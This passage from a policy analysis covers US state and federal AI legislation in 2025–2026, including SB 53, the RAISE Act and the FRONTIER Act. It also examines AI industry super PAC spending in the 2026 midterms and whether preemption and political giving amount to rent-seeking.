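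The results have been mixed. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's 2024 law against algorithmic discrimination. Before any court ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement in May 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The lawsuits only partly explain the change, because Polis had wanted to revise the law since he signed it. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that a Utah bill on advanced AI died in the state senate after the administration sent a letter opposing it. The bill's Republican sponsor later defeated a sitting state senator. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law even though CCIA had asked him to veto it.

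In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override conflicting parts of laws like Colorado's. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law.

### Two of the laws at stake

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The largest developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a weapon that kills more than 50 people. Developers must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law protects employees who report serious dangers.

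New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version would have prohibited developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Technology companies lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul for changes. She signed the act that December after legislators agreed to amendments that dropped the prohibition and brought most of the text into line with California's law. New York kept a shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and added an oversight office in its financial regulator. The amended act takes effect in January 2027.

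The table compares these laws with the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill introduced in July 2026.

| Law | Developers with the main duties | Maximum civil penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53 | Annual revenue above $500 million | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act as passed | More than $100 million spent on computing to train frontier models | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations |
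| RAISE Act as amended | Annual revenue above $500 million | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| FRONTIER Act as introduced | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | $10 million per violation per day for breaking an emergency order to suspend or restrict a model; $1 million per violation per day for other breaches |

Opponents of New York's RAISE Act did better in Albany than in Washington, winning a 90% cut in the act's penalties. Anthropic had endorsed SB 53, and both Anthropic and OpenAI spoke well of the final version of the RAISE Act while asking for a federal law.

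Neither law is expensive for the companies it covers. Google's parent company takes in $1 million in under two minutes, and most leading developers had already published safety frameworks voluntarily. If the companies had a large stake in preemption, it must have come mainly from other laws, on matters such as hiring, prices and children's use of chatbots, or from laws that states had yet to write. Nobody can reliably estimate what ten years without those laws would be worth to the companies, so it is hard to judge whether the industry's spending was in proportion to its stake.

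### The federal proposals of 2026

In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Two days earlier, Marsha Blackburn had released her own draft for a single federal rulebook (Marsha Blackburn's office, *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The draft was consistent with her vote in 2025, when she objected to blocking state laws before Congress had passed protections of its own.

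In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, followed with a draft that would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). They then narrowed the preemption and introduced the FRONTIER Act. Trahan's office explains in its *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) that the bill would bar states from imposing new duties on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. It names SB 53, the RAISE Act and an Illinois bill as targets. In return, large developers would undergo annual audits, the largest would need continuing assessment by a licensed outside body, and the commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

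Democrats then won both chambers in November. On November 19 Trahan announced a revision with "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would stay in force. The full text had not appeared by the end of the month.

As of December 2026, no federal statute preempts state AI laws, and SB 53 is in force. The new Congress meets in January. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) gives the Democrats 256 House seats and 55 Senate seats, well short of the two thirds needed to override a veto. Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that any bill will therefore have to be acceptable to Trump.

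### Is preemption a rent?

The argument that preemption is rent-seeking is strongest against the 2025 moratorium. In *Stop AI Preemption*, written for Public Citizen, Branch objects that the moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing even existing protections against discrimination and deepfakes. Suppose a state makes developers take precautions that cost them $10 million and prevent $30 million of harm. Blocking the law saves the developers $10 million and costs everyone else $30 million. The developers would gain only because of a government decision, and society would be $20 million worse off. The moratorium would have blocked such a law along with the bad ones because it did not distinguish between them. It would not have removed all liability, because its exception for generally applicable laws left room for many ordinary lawsuits.

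Supporters of preemption reply that state laws can themselves destroy value. Complying with fifty different rules at $50,000 each would cost $2.5 million, which Google would hardly notice and many start-ups could not pay. A model developed in one state is used in all the others, so a strict law in California can affect customers in Texas who had no vote on it. If the state rules cost more than the harm they prevent, removing them creates value, and the companies' savings are not a rent.

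The start-up argument is good against laws like Colorado's, which reached ordinary businesses using AI in hiring or lending, but weak against SB 53 and the RAISE Act, whose main duties fall only on developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Unless state rules contradict one another, companies can often follow the strictest one everywhere, which costs far less than running fifty separate compliance systems.

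The same argument makes the largest companies' motives harder to interpret. If differing state laws hurt start-ups most, those laws protect Google and Meta from competition, and a company trying to raise its rivals' costs would want to keep them. But Google and Meta's trade association fought for preemption, which suggests that the two companies wanted relief from the laws' requirements. Andreessen Horowitz invests in start-ups, so the argument is enough to explain its position.

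Anthropic's opposition needs the same scrutiny. In October 2025, Sacks accused the company of using fear to pursue regulatory capture. Anthropic already published a safety framework, so a law requiring one would demand little new work from it, while a competitor without one would have to write one. But Anthropic's main rivals had published frameworks too, so such a law would give it at most a small advantage.

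CCIA has tried to show that preemption creates value. Its chief economist estimated that preemption would bring the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, including $561 billion in tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Federal taxes take roughly 17% of national income, so that much revenue implies about $3.3 trillion of extra output, or nearly 1% of national output over that period. That is a large effect to attribute to state AI laws, and the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

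The FRONTIER Act as introduced is much harder to call a rent, because it would have replaced the state laws it targeted with stricter duties and higher penalties. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the moratorium, supported the bill, according to Capitol Releases. A company that mainly wanted uniform rules should have welcomed the bill, while one that mainly wanted fewer duties should have preferred the moratorium. CCIA was not among the nine organisations that Trahan's office quoted praising the bill, but one association's absence from a press release is weak evidence of what the industry wanted.

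## Super PACs and the 2026 midterm elections

In August 2025, eight weeks after the Senate struck the moratorium from the budget bill, a group of AI investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs backed by about $100 million. The network wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Public First, a rival network with significant backing from Anthropic, appeared some months later and wants stronger safeguards. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes Adam Kovacevich, head of the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, as saying that Leading the Future was a response to Anthropic's support for state AI laws.

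### The networks and their donors

Four people supplied nearly all the money in Leading the Future's main committee. *Leading the Future*, a profile in the newsletter Citation Needed, lists $25 million each from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million between them. The committee passes money to Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. A third arm, Building the Future, began running ads in mid-October 2026 for candidates who favour data centres. The network also includes Build American AI, a nonprofit that runs issue campaigns and does not have to disclose its donors.

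It is not always clear where super PAC money goes. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an investigation by The Intercept, the Leading the Future network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules.

Public First has the same structure. Former Democratic congressman Brad Carson leads its Jobs and Democracy PAC, and former Republican congressman Chris Stewart leads its Defending Our Values. Anthropic gave $20 million to their parent nonprofit, Public First Action, in February 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and five employees gave the super PACs about $3.2 million more, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*.

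Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, notes that Anthropic barred the nonprofit Public First Action from using the company's money on elections. A restricted gift can still support campaigns indirectly, by paying for a group's other work and freeing unrestricted money. Public First Action supplied about three quarters of the $20.7 million that Jobs and Democracy PAC had raised by the end of September, according to *Jobs and Democracy PAC*, part of a campaign-finance tracker run by Transformer, a publication on AI politics. Most of Public First Action's donors are unknown. The group said in June that it had raised $80 million, and Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reports that Anthropic had given nothing beyond the first $20 million.

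Meta set up its own committees to spend on state politics. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* lists Forge the Future, for races in Texas, and Making Our Tomorrow, for Illinois. By June the two had spent only $1.9 million, while two more Meta committees, with $45 million and $20 million, were dormant. State races are a sensible target for a company worried about state AI laws. WYSU (2026) reports that Leading the Future also funded a group supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida.

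### The Fairshake model

Leading the Future copied its methods from Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC, and shares a strategist with it. Fairshake raises a very large fund, spends some of it on friendly candidates in both parties, and uses the rest to punish a few opponents. Most of the friendly candidates would win anyway. Molly White, who writes Citation Needed, calls this a "back the winners" strategy in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026). A small sum rewards a likely member of Congress for loyalty and improves the super PAC's win rate, which makes its threats more credible.

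Kovacevich told Rogelberg that the threats are partly meant to warn other politicians what will happen if they push for AI regulation without the industry's input. Public First, by contrast, signals that politicians who lead on regulation can count on support. Such signals are cheap, since an $8 million campaign against one candidate works out to about $15,000 for each of the 535 members of Congress who might take note.

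The ads hardly need to mention AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) describes an American Mission ad that promoted Chris Gober, a Republican, as a "MAGA warrior" and referred to technology investment only as a way to "defeat China". In *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, Koltai (2026) found that the same network praised Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat, because he "fought back against MAGA". This makes sense if the aim is to win the candidate's gratitude. In a survey that Rogelberg cites, voters ranked AI 29th in importance among 39 issues, so an ad about AI policy would probably have moved few votes.

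### Counting the money

Published totals differ mostly because they count different things. NOTUS reports that Leading the Future raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. That figure comes from the committee and includes affiliated super PACs and nonprofits. The main committee's own filings show far less. Transformer's *Leading the Future* gives $75.5 million raised by the end of March 2026, and Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports that $25 million of it arrived that quarter, which leaves about $50 million for 2025. The other $75 million could have gone to the nonprofits or consisted partly of pledges. Adding the main committee's total to its affiliates' totals would count some money twice, since $24.5 million of the $25 million that Think Big had raised by mid-October came from Leading the Future, according to Transformer's *Think Big*.

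Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) finds that AI companies, executives and investors, including Anthropic, gave over $180 million to the industry's super PACs and non-disclosing groups. Stan's *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026), citing White's tracker, Tech Influence Watch, reports that super PACs spent $79 million on federal candidates across 68 House and Senate seats. Leading the Future spent about $38 million of that, Public First's party arms spent about $26 million, and smaller groups spent the rest.

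Public First puts its total at over $63 million. This could be higher than the federal figure because reports of federal independent expenditures leave out state races and a nonprofit's issue advertising. The widely quoted $250 million includes crypto spending, which White puts at $170 million. That leaves about $80 million for AI, which is consistent with the tracker's figure.

These figures are not final. The committees' post-election reports were due in early December, and as of December 1, Transformer's pages showed receipts for Public First's party arms only through September 30.

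### New York's 12th District

The most expensive fight was a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June 2026. Alex Bores, a state assemblyman who co-wrote the RAISE Act, was running for an open seat in Congress. Think Big spent over $8.1 million against him, essentially all that Leading the Future spent opposing candidates in the whole campaign. Jobs and Democracy PAC spent about $15 million supporting him. Rogelberg's figure of $19 million includes spending by other groups that favour regulation.

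Bores lost to another assemblyman, Micah Lasher, who won with 39% of the vote. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety and co-sponsored the RAISE Act, according to WYSU, yet no AI group spent heavily for or against him. On election night he told the two AI companies, "[I] won't be taking my cues from either of you." Leading the Future had spent money to defeat Bores, but the winner was no less likely to regulate AI. Its choice of target is more consistent with punishing a legislator for writing a law than with trying to change how the seat would vote.

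The AI money probably did not decide the result. Observers had expected Lasher to win, and Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, put $10 million behind him. Together with the $8 million spent against Bores, that came to $18 million, compared with $19 million on Bores's side. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that supports regulation, noted in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that Leading the Future did not publicly celebrate Bores's loss. Carson said he would welcome another such fight because this one had made AI safety a salient issue. Kovacevich replied, in an article posted by Encode, that "you only need to spin when you don't succeed".

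### The November results

AI groups spent much less on the general election than on the primaries. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on races for safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million unspent. White reports that nearly three quarters of the combined crypto and AI money went to competitive races, but crypto's $64 million in the Ohio Senate race accounts for much of that.

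In the general election, Leading the Future spent the most on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Two of its super PACs spent $4.8 million supporting her, by Stan's count. She lost to Annie Andrews, the Democrat, who had called her "Data Center Darline". On election day, voters also rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

The table shows the competitive races with AI money that *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) listed as decided the day after the election. Some of the money went to the primaries.

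| Race | AI group and spending | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future, $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | Lost |
| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (R) | Lost |
| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, $810,000 for Susan Collins (R) | Lost |
| Iowa Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, $171,000 for Ashley Hinson (R) | Lost |
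| Kansas Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, $81,000 for Roger Marshall (R) | Lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First, $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) | Lost |
| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future, $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R); Guardrails Alliance, $612,000 against her | Buckhout lost |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First, $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost |
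| Nebraska Senate | Public First, $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Won |

Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative AI group, while Guardrails Alliance describes itself as workers and activists who want stronger regulation. Public First called the election "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". The table does not really support this, because Democrats won every race in it except Nebraska, where Ricketts faced an independent. *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Democrats took at least seven Republican Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts. A national swing of that size explains the losses without AI as a factor, and it also defeated Public First's candidate in Alabama.

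Ten of Public First's 17 candidates won. Its record is worse when weighted by money, because 57% of its two party arms' spending went to the race of Bores, who lost. On the other side, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### What wins and losses can show

Leading the Future had backed 26 candidates whose primaries were over, and 25 of them had won, according to an article posted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. This record alone doesn't show that the group's spending changed the outcomes, because 26 candidates who each had a 95% chance of winning without help would also be expected to win about 25 primaries. A super PAC's win rate depends heavily on which races it chooses. White found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, and 10 of the 18 competitive races.

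Primaries in safe seats are a partial exception. When one party is sure to win in November, its primary in effect chooses the member of Congress, and half a million dollars is a large sum in a House primary. Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) describes three Republican primaries in March, two in Texas and one in North Carolina, in which Leading the Future spent at least that much on each winner. If any of those contests was close, the money may have had more effect than it could have had in November. In Illinois two weeks later, however, AI and crypto groups "spent big and lost often" (Fortune, 2026).

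Losses are also weak evidence, because if a legislator drops an AI bill after watching what happened to Bores, that won't show up in any election result. Leading the Future's unspent $20 million may still influence lawmakers as a threat. The crypto industry is the usual precedent. Fairshake claimed credit when Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio lost in 2024, and Congress passed a major crypto bill the next year, although President Trump also wanted that bill. Brown returned to the Senate in 2026 despite the $64 million that crypto groups spent to stop him, and White argues that lawmakers now have much less reason to be afraid.

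There is little evidence so far that AI money has frightened legislators. Lasher promised to pursue the same agenda as Bores. Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican whose AI bill the White House had opposed, attacked AI super PACs during his state senate campaign and won. But both politicians chose to speak up, and those who kept quiet would be harder to find. A proper test would compare how often legislators sponsored AI bills before and after the Bores race, and check whether the change was different for those more vulnerable to a primary challenge.

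### Who is seeking rents?

David Sacks's charge of "regulatory capture" against Anthropic can also be applied to its funding of Public First. On this view, Anthropic is paying for rules that would burden its rivals, particularly start-ups. Its defenders answer that the rules would bind Anthropic too and exempt small developers. They are right about SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, but mid-sized rivals above the $500 million revenue threshold would still be covered. If compliance cost $10 million a year, it would take 2% of revenue from a company at the threshold and 0.1% from one with revenue of $10 billion. Anthropic could therefore gain an advantage over mid-sized rivals, but most of its important competitors are large enough that the cost would matter little to them.

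Critics of Leading the Future say its donors are buying freedom from oversight. At its launch, the network said it would oppose policies that stifle innovation or help China overtake the United States (Fortune, 2025). That is a reasonable objection to the RAISE Act as Bores and his colleagues first passed it, because its ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk could have delayed American products. It is a weak objection to requiring developers to publish a safety framework, since most leading developers already do so. The network's response to a strict national law like the FRONTIER Act would be a better guide to its motives.

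Both accusations of rent-seeking hold only if the rules are expensive, and SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act cost large developers little. The spending makes more sense as an attempt to influence future laws, and the two sides disagree about whether those laws would create or destroy value.

The donors' finances are slightly more informative about motive. Campaign Legal Center values OpenAI and Anthropic at close to $1 trillion each. A policy that added 0.1% to either company's value would be worth about $1 billion, so a $20 million company gift would pay for itself if it made that policy 2 percentage points more likely. Anthropic's gift to Public First Action is therefore easy to justify as an investment, whatever its motive. An individual donor gains only through his or her own holdings, so needs a larger effect to break even. This makes conviction a more plausible motive for the gifts from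 the Brockmans and from Anthropic's employees, though some of them may own enough stock for self-interest alone to explain their gifts.

Free-riding also makes each side's spending harder to explain. Light national rules would benefit Google and Microsoft as well as Andreessen Horowitz's start-ups, yet a few donors provided nearly all of Leading the Future's money. Andreessen Horowitz invests across the industry, so its founders may have enough at stake to pay even if others don't. Safer AI would benefit almost everyone, so Anthropic's spending to promote it suggests either conviction or some private advantage, such as a reputation for safety that customers will pay for.
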